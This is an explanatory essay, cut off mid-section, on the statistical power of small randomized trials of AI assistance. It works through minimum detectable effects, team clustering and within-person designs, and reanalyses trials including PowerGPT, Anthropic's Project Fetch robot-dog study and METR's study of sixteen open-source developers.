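# Statistical power of small randomized trials of AI assistance

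## How a trial's size limits what it can detect

A randomized trial of AI assistance measures uplift, the difference that access to an AI tool makes to people's performance on a task. Uplift can be negative, meaning that access makes performance worse. Researchers randomly assign participants to an AI arm, which may use the tool, or a control group, which works without it. Both groups do the same or comparable work, and the researchers compare them on an outcome such as the time taken or the share of correct answers.

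Random assignment makes the comparison fair. If participants chose for themselves, the AI arm might fill up with enthusiasts, or with people who were struggling, and nobody could separate the effect of the tool from the effect of those traits. With random assignment, the participants in the two arms differ only by luck, but luck matters a great deal in a small group. Trials with skilled professionals are often small, because such people are few and their time is expensive. Some of the most cited evidence on AI and expert work comes from trials with eight, sixteen or a few dozen participants. A trial of that size is likely to detect an effect only if the effect is quite large, and fairly simple arithmetic gives a good idea of how large.

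### From luck to a minimum detectable effect

In a hypothetical trial, sixteen lawyers review the same contract, eight with an AI assistant and eight without. Unaided, the review takes an hour on average, with a standard deviation of 20 minutes, so about two thirds of lawyers need between 40 and 80 minutes. Even if the AI has no effect, the two groups' average times will differ because one group will happen to include more of the fast lawyers. The standard error is the typical distance, caused by chance, between a trial's estimate and the true effect. Here it is 10 minutes.

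Researchers call a result statistically significant if a difference at least that large would turn up less than 5 percent of the time if the tool had no effect. The 5 percent is the significance level, and the probability they compute from the data is the p-value. In a large trial, a result is significant if the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero in either direction. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, and in the long run 95 of every 100 such intervals contain the true effect. If the interval excludes zero, the result is significant. People often misread a p-value of 0.03 as a 3 percent chance that the finding is wrong, an error that Third Bit's *Quantitative Methods*, a teaching text on software experiments, corrects. The calculation assumes that there is no effect, so it cannot give the probability that this assumption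 is true.

The significance threshold guards against false alarms, but a trial can also miss an effect that exists. Power is the probability that a trial gives a statistically significant result when a true effect of a stated size exists. Researchers conventionally aim for 80 percent. *A Power Primer* (Cohen, 1992) presents this number as a compromise, because much less power would make misses too likely and much more would require samples that probably exceed researchers' resources. With 80 percent power and the usual 5 percent significance level, the risk of missing the effect is 20 percent, four times the risk of a false alarm when there is no effect.

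Together the two conventions fix the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect a given trial would detect with 80 percent power. Bloom (1995), in *Minimum Detectable Effects*, recommended it as a simple way to report how sensitive an experiment is, and it takes two steps to derive. If researchers repeated a trial many times, their estimates would pile up in a bell curve centered on the true effect, with a width that depends on the standard error. An estimate has to clear 1.96 standard errors to be significant. In any bell curve, 80 percent of the values lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below the center. So 80 percent of the estimates clear the bar exactly when the center sits 0.84 standard errors beyond it:

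minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

Bloom's own multiple was 2.49 because he used a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the hoped-for direction and so has a lower threshold for significance. He thought evaluators should use one-sided tests more often, since a job training program that does nothing and one that does harm call for much the same decision. This argument seems weaker for AI assistance, because a slowdown would itself be an important finding. A 2025 trial with sixteen software developers found that AI assistance slowed them down.

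It is easy to confuse the minimum detectable effect with the smallest estimate that can reach significance. *Why Estimates Below the Minimum Detectable Effect Can Be Statistically Significant*, a note from MDRC, which evaluates social programs, addresses this confusion. An estimate needs to be only 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, which is about 70 percent of the minimum detectable effect. A trial can therefore produce a significant estimate below its minimum detectable effect without anything having gone wrong, although it had less than an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect that small.

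### How many people an effect requires

The standard error depends on how much individuals vary and on how many of them there are. Write σ for the standard deviation of individual outcomes and n for the number of people in each arm. The average of n people has a variance of σ²/n. The difference between two such averages has twice that variance, because the luck of both arms enters into it. Taking the square root gives

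standard error = σ × √(2/n)

For the lawyers this is 20 × √(2/8), or 10 minutes. Multiplying by 2.8 and dividing by σ expresses the effect in standard deviations. Statisticians call the result the standardized effect, d, which is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation of individual outcomes.

d = 2.8 × √(2/n), and therefore n = 2 × 2.8² / d² ≈ 16/d²

Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* gives the same derivation, calls the result Lehr's equation, and uses IQ testing as an example. To detect a 10-point difference between two groups when scores have a standard deviation of 20, researchers need 16/0.5², or 64, people in each group, which matches the number in Cohen's table.

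The formula divides by the square of the effect size, so small effects need large, expensive trials. Detecting d = 1 takes 16 people per arm, d = 0.5 takes 64, and d = 0.25 takes 256. Quadrupling the sample only halves the standard error, so halving the detectable effect takes four times as many people and costs roughly four times as much.

For very small trials, the rule understates the minimum detectable effect because researchers have to estimate σ from the same few participants, and that estimate is imprecise. Student's t distribution corrects for this. With four people per arm, an estimate has to lie at least 2.45 standard errors from zero, instead of 1.96, to be statistically significant. The formula in J-PAL's *Power calculations*, a guide from a research network that runs randomized evaluations, includes this correction and gives the corrected figures below. The last column shows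 the chance that a randomly chosen AI user does better than a randomly chosen member of the control group if the true effect equals the minimum.

| People per arm | Simple rule, 4/√n | Smallest detectable d, corrected | AI user does better in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 95 of 100 pairs |
| 8 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 86 of 100 pairs |
| 12 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 80 of 100 pairs |
| 16 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 77 of 100 pairs |
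| 25 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 72 of 100 pairs |
| 50 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 66 of 100 pairs |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 61 of 100 pairs |

*Two equal arms, one outcome per person, 5 percent two-sided significance, 80 percent power.*

With eight lawyers per arm, the minimum detectable effect is d = 1.5, or 30 minutes saved on a one-hour job. If the AI saved ten minutes, which most law firms would welcome, the trial would have about a 15 percent chance of a significant result.

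An effect of d = 1.5 is very large for research on people. It would put the average AI user ahead of about 93 percent of the control group. Cohen's labels for d are small at 0.2, medium at 0.5 and large at 0.8, although Lakens, in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* (2013), cautioned that these values are arbitrary and that a small effect can matter a lot. In a well-known illustration repeated in *How to Make Sense of Reliability?*, the man is taller than the woman on 92 of 100 blind dates, which corresponds to a d of about 2. The difference in weight between men and women is less extreme. Uri Simonsohn calculated on the blog Data Colada in 2015 that a study would need 92 people in total to detect it reliably. A study of eight men and eight women would find a significant difference only about one time in five.

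In psychology, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) called their own earlier recommendation of at least 20 observations per group "a comically low threshold". *MTurk vs. The Lab* (Simmons, 2014) describes an online survey that needed 47 people per group to detect that people who like eggs eat egg salad more often than people who don't. Rules of thumb in software research can be optimistic too. According to Third Bit, studies with 20 to 30 participants can detect only effects above d = 0.8. That is about right for 26 people in each arm, but if the 20 to 30 are the whole trial, the minimum detectable effect is between d = 1.1 and d = 1.3.

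Even the corrected figures are accurate only if everyone sticks to their assignment. To account for departures, J-PAL's formula divides the minimum detectable effect by the difference between the arms in the share of people who actually use the tool. If 90 percent of the AI arm and 20 percent of the control group use one, the minimum rises by 43 percent, and the trial needs about twice as many people to offset the increase. An uneven split between the arms raises the minimum much less. Bloom calculated that dividing participants 60/40 instead of 50/50 raises it by 2 percent, and 70/30 by 9 percent.

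The least certain input is usually σ, which researchers have to guess before they have any data. Columbia University says that sample-size calculations "are ballpark estimates, and the ballpark is large". In its simulation of the IQ example, the assumed difference and the assumed standard deviation each varied by about a point, and the required sample ranged from 30 to 160 per group.

### Measuring time as a ratio

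Most trials of AI assistance measure completion times, which rarely follow a normal distribution, as Rummel (2017) noted in a study of usability tests for business software. Times can't fall below zero, but there is almost no limit to how long a person can be stuck, so one very slow participant can dominate the average. If nine people take 7 minutes and a tenth takes 100, the mean is about 16 minutes, more than twice as long as nine of the ten people took.

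Taking logarithms of task times shortens their long tail. The essay *About Time* describes how a researcher at the software company SAP, after every distribution test had failed, sorted some task times, plotted them on a log scale and got a straight line. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives the geometric mean, which is 9 minutes for the ten people above. In simulations based on 61 usability tasks, Sauro and Lewis found that the geometric mean estimated the center with 13 percent less error than the median.

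The matching measure for comparing two arms is the log time ratio, the natural logarithm of the ratio of time with AI to time without it. Halving the time gives −0.69, doubling it gives +0.69, and a 20 percent saving gives −0.22. Speedups and slowdowns by the same factor therefore count equally, and a given ratio has the same value for a ten-minute job as for a ten-hour one. Dividing the log time ratio by the standard deviation of log times gives d, so the same sample-size formula applies.

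The standard deviation of log times is roughly equal to the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the raw times divided by their mean. If that is 30 percent, detecting a 20 percent time saving requires 29 people per arm by Columbia University's version of the formula. If it is 50 percent, meaning about two thirds of people finish within a factor of 1.65 of the typical time, detecting the same saving requires about 80 per arm. At 50 percent, a trial with eight people per arm can reliably detect a saving of at least 53 percent, one with 25 per arm a saving of at least 33 percent, and one with 100 per arm a saving of at least 18 percent. A trial with eight per arm could reliably detect a slowdown only if AI more than doubled the time.

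### The PowerGPT trial

PowerGPT is a chat system that connects a language model to statistical software to help clinical researchers work out how many patients a study needs. *Empowering Clinical Trial Design through AI* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested it with 36 people recruited at the University of Pennsylvania and UTHealth Houston. Some were statisticians and others came from fields such as computer science and biomedicine. The trial had parallel arms, the simplest design, in which each person stays in one arm throughout.

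The trial randomly assigned 18 people to each arm. The AI group received brief training and could use only PowerGPT. The control group could use textbooks, statistical software and web search, but no AI. Everyone worked on the same eight problems with a three-hour limit, naming the right statistical test and calculating the minimum sample size for each. One person assigned to PowerGPT is missing from the results, so they compare 17 people with 18 controls.

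| Outcome | PowerGPT | Control | Difference (95% confidence interval) | Standard errors from zero, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test selection, completed | 99.3% | 88.9% | 10.4 points (4.3 to 16.4) | 1.4 |
| Test selection, correct | 95.6% | 83.6% | 12.0 points (3.9 to 20.0) | 1.2 |
| Sample size, completed | 99.3% | 77.8% | 21.5 points (13.8 to 29.1) | 2.1 |
| Sample size, correct | 94.1% | 55.4% | 38.7 points (27.9 to 49.6) | 3.0 |
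| Minutes per question | 4.0 | 9.3 | 5.3 minutes (3.1 to 7.6) | 1.8 |

The accuracy figures count only completed answers, which makes the control group's performance look better than it was. Of all the sample-size questions posed, PowerGPT users got about 93 percent right and the control group about 43 percent.

These are large differences, and Lu and colleagues reported all of them as significant. But their confidence intervals are narrower than a sample of 35 people justifies. The unit of randomization is whatever chance assigns to AI or no AI, such as a person, a team or a task. In this trial it was a person, but the percentages match counts out of 136 and 144 answers, and the significance tests compared answers rather than people. Someone who gets one sample-size problem wrong is presumably more likely to get the next one wrong, so eight answers from one person carry less information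 than one answer from each of eight people.

Eight answers from one person carry less information than eight answers from different people. How much less depends on how alike each person's answers were, which Lu and colleagues did not report. The harshest assumption is that a person's eight answers all have the same outcome, which leaves the trial with only 35 independent observations. The last column of the table gives each difference in standard errors on that assumption. With 35 people, a difference must exceed 2.03 standard errors to be statistically significant. The gap in sample-size accuracy is well above that threshold, and the gap in sample-size completion is barely above it. Both results for test selection fall below it.

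The evidence for a time difference is stronger on a log scale than in minutes, largely because some statistical novices in the control group needed more than 100 minutes for a single question. The median times of 2.9 and 6.9 minutes give a log time ratio of −0.87, a saving of 58 percent. The spread of the middle half of the times implies a standard deviation of about 0.9 in log time. In the worst case, where each person's times are perfectly alike, the difference would still be about 2.7 standard errors from zero. The times are unlikely to be that similar, so the true figure is probably higher. It seems safe to conclude that PowerGPT made people faster and much more accurate at calculating sample sizes.

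The trial might not have detected a more ordinary effect. With groups of 17 and 18 people, the minimum detectable effect is d = 0.98. Averaging each person's times over eight questions removes some of the variation. If that lowered the standard deviation of log times to 0.5, the smallest time saving the trial could reliably detect would be 39 percent. A true saving of 20 percent would have had about a one-in-four chance of reaching significance. The trial detected an effect because the effect was huge. The conditions favored this, since the tool's makers had built it for this kind of problem and the alternative was a textbook and a search engine.

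The two arms also differed by chance in their prior experience. Eight of the 18 people in the control group had used other power-analysis software before, compared with two of the 17 PowerGPT users. This probably worked against PowerGPT, so it hardly threatens the main result, but an imbalance of that size could as easily have favored PowerGPT.

In their symposium abstract, Lu and colleagues also concluded that PowerGPT closed the gap between statisticians and non-statisticians, because both groups got about 94 percent of the sample-size calculations they completed right. That comparison involved ten statisticians and seven others. If each person, rather than each answer, counts as one observation, a comparison of that size can reliably detect only a difference of about d = 1.5, so a sizable gap might remain.

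### Where trials of this size stand

A trial with 36 people is fairly small for this kind of research, though not the smallest. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports on 16 uplift studies, 15 of them randomized, that practitioners discussed with the researchers in 2025. Samples ranged from under 20 people to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and only three studies had more than 1,000. If each study had two equal arms and one outcome per person, the smallest detectable effect would be about d = 0.08 for the largest study, 0.54 for a study of median size, and 1.4 for one with 18 participants.

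## When whole teams are compared

The calculations so far treat participants as independent, which is reasonable when people work alone. Teammates share plans, mistakes and the help of their strongest member, so their results tend to be similar. Sixteen people in four teams therefore provide less evidence about the effect of AI than sixteen people working alone. The size of the loss depends on the intraclass correlation, the share of outcome variance that members of the same team have in common. It is 0 if teammates' results are no more alike than those of people on different teams, and 1 if all members of a team get the same result.

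### The design effect

Write ρ for the intraclass correlation and m for the number of people in a team. The average of m independent results has a variance of σ²/m. In a team, each member also has something in common with each of the other m − 1, and averaging doesn't remove the common part. It multiplies the variance by

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Dividing the number of participants by the design effect gives the number of people working alone who would provide as much information. If ρ is 0.25, teams of four have a design effect of 1 + 3 × 0.25 = 1.75, so 40 people in ten teams count as about 23. If ρ is 1, the design effect is 4 and they count as ten, one per team.

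Suppose the sixteen lawyers from the earlier example sit in four teams of four, two with AI and two without. Each lawyer still reviews a separate copy of the contract, but teammates talk as they work. With ρ at 0.25, the standard error rises from 10 minutes to 13. The threshold for significance rises proportionally more, from 2.1 standard errors to 4.3, because the trial now has only four independent units from which to estimate how much teams vary. The minimum detectable effect therefore goes from 30 minutes to 71. The review takes an hour without AI, so the trial would have less than 80 percent power even if AI cut that time to zero.

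Researchers can ignore the resemblance between teammates in some designs. *Assessing potential sources of clustering in individually randomised trials* (Kahan and Morris, 2013) showed that significance tests are distorted when members of a group resemble each other in both their outcomes and the treatment they get. Giving AI to half of each team would avoid the second condition, but the half with AI would probably pass its suggestions to the half without, which medical researchers call contamination. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* (Hemming and Taljaard, 2023) names contamination as the most common justification for randomizing whole groups. It still recommends randomizing the smallest unit possible, because allowing for contamination often takes fewer extra participants than allowing for clustering.

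They also advise adding groups rather than enlarging them. A trial of AI in university teaching, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), had 7,200 students, but it randomized whole courses, so that everyone in a course had equal access. The students were in 67 classes of about 107 each, and 17 of those classes were repeats of courses already in the trial. If ρ were 0.1, the 7,200 students would count as roughly 620 independent students. Doubling the size of every class would raise that to about 640, while doubling the number of classes would raise it to 1,240.

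### Project Fetch

*Project Fetch* (November 2025) describes a two-team trial that Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, ran that August. Eight Anthropic researchers and engineers, none with extensive experience with robots, spent a day in a warehouse trying to make four-legged robots fetch beach balls. Anthropic randomly assigned four to a team with Claude and four to a team without it.

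The day had three phases. In the first, the teams steered their robot dogs with the manufacturer's controller, and nobody expected Claude to help. In the second, they had to connect their own computers to the robot, read data from its camera and lidar (a laser sensor that maps the surroundings), and write a program to steer it to the ball. In the third, the robot had to find and fetch the ball by itself.

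The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. On the tasks both teams completed, the Claude team took about half the time. *Project Fetch: Phase two* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) gives totals of 181 minutes with Claude and 361 without for the four shared programming tasks, a log time ratio of −0.69. Neither team got its robot to fetch the ball autonomously. The Claude team came close. Its robot could locate the ball, walk to it and push it around.

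Most of Claude's advantage came from connecting to the hardware. There are several ways to connect to this robot, and the team without Claude believed some incorrect advice online, discarded the easiest method and still had no connection by lunch. It later moved on to the last phase with only the camera working, while one member kept working on the lidar and connected to it near the end of the day. The organizers had eventually given this team a hint, which presumably shortened its times and made the gap between the teams look smaller, though it is not known by how much.

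The team without Claude was faster at writing its steering program and at tracking the robot's position. Its steering program showed the operator only occasional still images, while the Claude team's streamed video. The Claude team nearly solved position tracking in about the same time as the other team, but its coordinates were flipped. It then tried a different approach, which failed, and went back to fix the error. The Claude team also wrote about nine times as much code, some of it for side projects such as steering the robot with conversational commands.

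Anthropic acknowledged that two teams were "an obviously small sample size", that the trial lasted only a day and that the tasks had little practical value. The participants were volunteers who used Claude every day. Anthropic expected a narrower gap among people less familiar with AI, who would need time to learn the tool and would be less disoriented without it. It noted that the trial did not test whether Claude could do robotics work on its own.

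### Why two teams cannot give a significant result

In a randomization test, the researcher supposes that AI made no difference, so each team would have had the same results with or without it, and chance decided only which teams got it. The researcher lists every possible random assignment and calculates the difference between the arms for each. The p-value is the share of assignments with a difference at least as large as the one observed. This test doesn't require the assumption that results follow a bell curve.

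With two teams, there are two possible assignments, the real one and the one with the teams swapped. Both give a difference of the same size, so the two-sided p-value is 1, however much faster the Claude team was. With more teams, the smallest possible p-value is 2 divided by the number of possible assignments, because swapping the two arms in the most extreme assignment always gives a difference of the same size.

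| Teams per arm | Possible assignments | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2/2 = 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| 3 | 20 | 2/20 = 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 2/70 = 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 2/252 = 0.008 |
| 6 | 924 | 2/924 = 0.002 |

A trial needs at least four teams per arm to reach significance at the 5 percent level, as Hemming and Taljaard point out. With four, every team with AI has to beat every team without it, because the next most extreme result has a p-value of 0.057. For that to happen 80 percent of the time, AI would have to improve team results by roughly 2.9 standard deviations.

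Anthropic randomly assigned individuals rather than ready-made teams, and there are 70 ways to split eight people into a group of four with Claude and a group of four without. The trial still could not have reached p = 0.029, because all but two of these splits would have created different teams, and nobody knows how those would have done. If Claude had no effect, the only alternative assignment with known results is the one that gives Claude to the other team.

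More conventional tests have the same problem. Jamshidi-Naeini, Golzarri-Arroyo and colleagues (2023), in *Only one cluster per condition is an invalid design*, criticized a depression trial in Thailand that compared 41 patients at one hospital with 41 at another. The degrees of freedom, the independent pieces of information left for estimating chance variation, equal the number of groups minus two, which here is zero. The trial could not separate any difference between the treatments from the difference between the hospitals, and the critics said it should not count as a randomized trial. Project Fetch has the same structure with far fewer people.

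Counting the eight people as independent would be a serious mistake, because each team had only one robot and one completion time. If an analyst assigns each member the team's time, all four members of the faster team beat all four members of the slower one, and the test gives p = 0.029. The result would be the same whichever team won and whether or not Claude had any effect, as long as the teams didn't tie.

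Treating the tasks as independent is a subtler mistake. The same four people on each team attempted all eight, and a wrong approach to the connection delayed every task that depended on it. Adding tasks would give a more precise measure of how these two teams differed, but it would not show how much of the difference came from Claude. Even if the tasks were treated as independent, the difference in completion, seven out of eight against six out of eight, would be far from significant. Anthropic also analyzed transcripts of the teams' conversations and reported that the difference in net emotional expression was not statistically significant, but with one team per arm, no valid test could have found it significant.

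### What a two-team trial can still show

One success is enough to show that something is possible. Project Fetch showed that four people without robotics expertise could get a robot dog to find a ball and push it around within a day with Claude's help. It is weaker evidence that they needed Claude, because the team without Claude also completed most of the tasks.

Close observation can also suggest which tasks the AI helped with. Anthropic's staff watched the team without Claude lose hours to bad advice about connecting to the hardware, while the team with Claude quickly tried several methods. Hardware connection is therefore a good candidate for a larger trial, and the steering program is a much less promising one. That Claude made the difference remains a hypothesis, since another unaided team might have picked the easy method at once.

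Whether the halving of time means anything more depends on how much teams' times vary anyway, which has to be estimated from outside the trial. If the standard deviation of log times between teams were 0.5, the standard error of the log time ratio would be 0.5 × √2, or 0.71. The 95 percent confidence interval would run from one eighth of the time to twice the time, and the trial could reliably detect only a saving of about 86 percent or more. For the observed halving to be significant, the standard deviation would have to be below 0.25, with about two thirds of teams finishing within a factor of 1.28 of the typical time. Assuming so little variation seems optimistic for novices, who can spend a morning stuck on a connection. Ilie and colleagues report that a coworker with more robotics experience later programmed the autonomous fetching that neither team had managed. Changing a single team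 member might therefore have changed the result considerably.

### The second phase

In the June 2026 follow-up, Ilie and colleagues ran a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, on the programming tasks three times, without new human teams. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the initial prompt, and approved the model's commands and each move to the next task. The model took 9 minutes 35 seconds on average for the four tasks that both human teams had completed, about 19 times as fast as the team with Claude and 38 times as fast as the team without. Opus 4.1, the model from the original trial, could not do the tasks alone.

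The comparison left out both the tasks that involved a physical controller and the time a person needed to retrieve the ball with the model's steering program. Opus 4.7 also failed at autonomous fetching. It could get the robot behind the ball and knock the ball toward the starting point, but it couldn't control the ball well enough to bring it back.

A 19-fold gap is too large to attribute to chance differences between teams, even if teams vary widely in speed. If the natural log of completion time had a standard deviation of 0.5 across teams, the Claude team would have to be nearly six standard deviations slower than a typical team for luck to explain the whole gap. So it seems safe to say that the newer model was much faster on these tasks than teams of this kind.

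However, this provides little evidence about uplift, because nobody in the follow-up did the work with AI assistance. The three runs measure how consistent the model is, not how much human teams vary. Participants were also not randomly assigned to 2025 or 2026. The original comparison between people with and without Claude still has only one team in each arm.

### Trials with more teams

Other researchers have randomized AI access across many more teams. The table below gives the minimum detectable effect for comparing two arms, in standard deviations of team results.

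| Trial | People | Teams | Teams per arm | Smallest detectable d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, robot dogs | 8 | 2 | 1 | none |
| RAND, attack planning | 36 | 12 | 4 and 8 | 1.9 |
| ChatGPT for professional tasks | 435 | 122 | about 41 | 0.63 |
| Huang and colleagues, product design | 444 | 148 | 29 or 30 | 0.74 |
| Procter & Gamble, new products | 482 | 241 | 115 and 126 | 0.36 |

The RAND trial shows how far differences between teams can obscure the effect of a tool. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked three-person teams to play terrorists and write attack plans, which experts scored for feasibility. Each of four scenarios had one team with only the internet and one team for each of two language models, so comparing either model with the internet alone involves four teams per arm. A randomization test that respects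 the scenarios can swap teams only within a scenario, which leaves 16 assignments and a smallest possible p-value of 0.125. Four teams per arm would be just enough for significance if the test could also swap teams across scenarios.

Mouton and colleagues concluded that differences in the teams' skills and approach probably mattered much more than access to a language model. They also included a few teams with unusual backgrounds. Walsh (2024) noted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that one of these, a team highly experienced with language models, scored almost twice as high as the corresponding regular teams.

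Larger trials suffer less from low power, but they are expensive. *Generative AI Enhances Team Performance and Reduces Need for Traditional Teams* (2024) describes an experiment in which 122 teams had no AI, one ChatGPT access point or one for each member. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, had 103 teams check published research. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Too Late to Prune*, recruited 450 students for a product-design task with five schedules of AI access. They analyzed results by team and calculated in advance that 30 teams per arm would give 80 percent power to detect an effect of d = 0.74. If the 90 people in each arm had worked alone, the trial could have detected an effect of d = 0.42 with the same power. Teams with AI access while generating ideas outperformed teams with access while selecting them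 by 0.62 standard deviations (p = 0.021 in a randomization test).

An experiment with 241 teams can be too small to detect a modest effect. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports on an experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, where pairs of professionals developed product ideas with or without AI. Pairs with AI scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher than pairs without it (p = 0.242). The experiment would have needed about 700 pairs per arm to reliably detect a true difference of that size.

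When the number of teams is fixed, Hemming and Taljaard recommend having every team work under both conditions, as long as the effects of one period don't carry over into the next. Each team is then compared with itself, which removes lasting differences between teams from the comparison.

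## Giving each expert many tasks

The advice to have every team work both with and without AI applies to individuals too. A lawyer, for example, can review some contracts with an AI assistant and others without. This within-person design is the main reason a trial with a dozen or so experts can give a usable estimate of uplift.

### Why repeated tasks help

Some of the variation in completion times comes from lasting differences between people, and the rest comes from the tasks themselves and from good and bad days. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is here the share of variance that tasks of the same person have in common. Suppose N people each do m tasks, and chance assigns half of each person's tasks to AI. The lasting differences drop out, which leaves

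standard error = 2σ × √((1 − ρ)/(N × m))

A high ρ makes the estimate less precise when researchers randomize whole teams, but more precise in a within-person design because more of the variation cancels.

The review times of the sixteen lawyers in the earlier example had a standard deviation of 20 minutes. If half of the variance reflects lasting differences between lawyers, as assumed in the table, ρ is 0.5.

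| Design with 16 lawyers | Contracts reviewed | Standard error | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One contract each, half the lawyers get AI | 16 | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 16 contracts each, half the lawyers get AI | 256 | 7.3 minutes | 22 minutes |
| Two contracts each, one of them with AI | 32 | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 16 contracts each, half of them with AI | 256 | 1.8 minutes | 5 minutes |

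Extra contracts help only a little if each lawyer stays in one arm. Even with unlimited contracts, the standard error would be 7.1 minutes, because one arm would still have more of the fast lawyers. Randomizing contracts instead of lawyers lowers the minimum detectable effect to 5 minutes. Researchers would need 512 lawyers to match that with one contract each. The calculation assumes that AI saves every lawyer the same amount of time.

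The version with two contracts is a simple crossover trial, in which each participant works once under each condition. Researchers usually have half the participants start with AI and half without, so that practice and fatigue affect both conditions alike. Varying the order doesn't prevent carryover, in which the effect of one condition lasts into the next. Researchers testing a drug can wait for it to leave the body, but a lawyer who has learned from an AI assistant how to spot a bad clause keeps that skill. Her later unaided reviews are faster as a result, so the trial underestimates the benefit of the AI.

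### METR's trial with 16 developers

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, used a within-person design to test whether AI speeds up expert programmers. They ran this trial, mentioned earlier, at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and found that AI slowed the sixteen developers down.

The developers regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and it had about 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and METR asked them to break up any that would take more than two hours. The developers then forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. After the forecasts, METR flipped a simulated coin for each task to decide whether the developer could use AI on it.

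When the coin allowed AI, developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none. When it didn't, they had to work without generative AI. The tool they mainly used was Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Developers chose the order of their tasks, usually recorded their screens, and reported how long each task took, including changes made after another developer reviewed the code. Between February and June 2025, they completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

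Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent longer. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and after the trial they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Economics experts predicted a cut of 39 percent, and machine learning experts predicted 38 percent.

### How forecasts sharpen the estimate

Becker and colleagues estimated the effect with a regression, an equation that they fitted to all 246 tasks at once:

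log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast) + ε

The variable AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and the forecast is the developer's prediction of the time without AI. The coefficient β is the log ratio of time on AI-allowed tasks to time on unaided tasks with the same forecast. The estimate was about 0.17, or 19 percent more time when AI was allowed. The residual, ε, is the variation that neither AI access nor the forecast explains.

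The tasks took anywhere from minutes to hours, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. Forecasts of these times account for much of the variation. Their correlation with actual times was 0.64 for AI-allowed tasks and 0.59 for the others. Adjusting for a variable with correlation r removes a share r² of the variance, which multiplies the standard deviation by √(1 − r²). If r were 0.6 on the log scale, the forecasts would remove 36 percent of the variance and reduce the standard deviation by a fifth. Without the forecasts, METR would have needed 56 percent more tasks to get the same precision. With the same number of tasks, the same estimate would have had a p-value of about 0.08 instead of 0.03.

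The developers made their forecasts before the coin flip, so the assignment could not have influenced the forecasts. Adjusting for something that happens after the flip is risky because the assignment may have affected it. For example, if AI leads developers to write more code, adjusting for the amount of code would hide part of AI's effect on time.

The forecasts also help correct for chance differences in difficulty between the two groups of tasks. The average forecast of the time needed without AI was 116 minutes for the AI-allowed tasks and 106 minutes for the others, so the AI-allowed tasks were probably a bit harder, though the difference was far from significant (p = 0.28). The raw average time was 34 percent higher with AI allowed. Dividing by the ratio of the average forecasts reduces this to about 22 percent, close to the regression's 19 percent.

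Becker and colleagues left separate terms for each developer's speed out of the main regression because they explained very little once the regression included the forecasts, presumably since slower developers gave longer forecasts. A version with these terms gave a similar result.

### What the trial could detect

The published confidence interval is enough to calculate the trial's power. The calculation has to use logarithms because the regression does. The interval's limits, 1.02 and 1.39 times the unaided time, have logarithms of 0.020 and 0.329.

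| Derived quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | (0.329 − 0.020)/(2 × 1.96) | 0.079 |
| Distance of the estimate from zero | 0.174/0.079 | 2.2 standard errors, p ≈ 0.03 |
| Residual standard deviation | 0.079/√(1/136 + 1/110) | 0.62 |
| Minimum detectable effect | 2.8 × 0.079 | 0.22, or 20% less time or 25% more |

*Calculated from the published interval and task counts. Becker and colleagues' own figures are the interval and the counts.*

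A residual standard deviation of 0.62 means that about two thirds of tasks took between roughly half and twice the time the regression predicted. With that much noise, a trial in which the same 16 developers did one task each could have reliably detected only a time saving of about 60 percent or more. Having them do 246 tasks in total lowered this threshold to 20 percent.

The trial was still too small to detect smaller effects reliably. If AI had saved 10 percent of the developers' time, the trial would have had about a 27 percent chance of a significant result. Raising that chance to 80 percent would take about 1,070 tasks, or more than 2,000 hours of expert work. Even a true slowdown of 19 percent would give a significant result in only about 60 percent of trials like this one.

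The trial shows quite convincingly that AI did not save the developers as much time as they expected, and less convincingly that it slowed them down. The estimate is 5.7 standard errors from the 24 percent saving they had forecast, but only 2.2 standard errors from zero. METR (2025) also considered the slowdown "less statistically robust" than the finding that people misjudge how much AI speeds them up. It put the slowdown in the headline anyway, because it thought that talking only about overestimates would not do justice to a measured effect.

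### Sixteen developers or 246 tasks?

The calculations above treat the 246 tasks as independent. Becker and colleagues used HC3 standard errors, which allow the amount of noise to vary between tasks but assume that the noise in one task is unrelated to the noise in any other. Yet all of a developer's tasks involve the same person and usually the same code. Counting tasks as independent would have been a mistake in the two-team robot trial, so why should it be acceptable here?

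The difference comes from how tasks were assigned. All of a robot team's tasks were in the same arm, so anything that slowed the team down affected only the results with Claude or only the results without it. METR randomized each task separately, so a slow developer's tasks were spread across both conditions.

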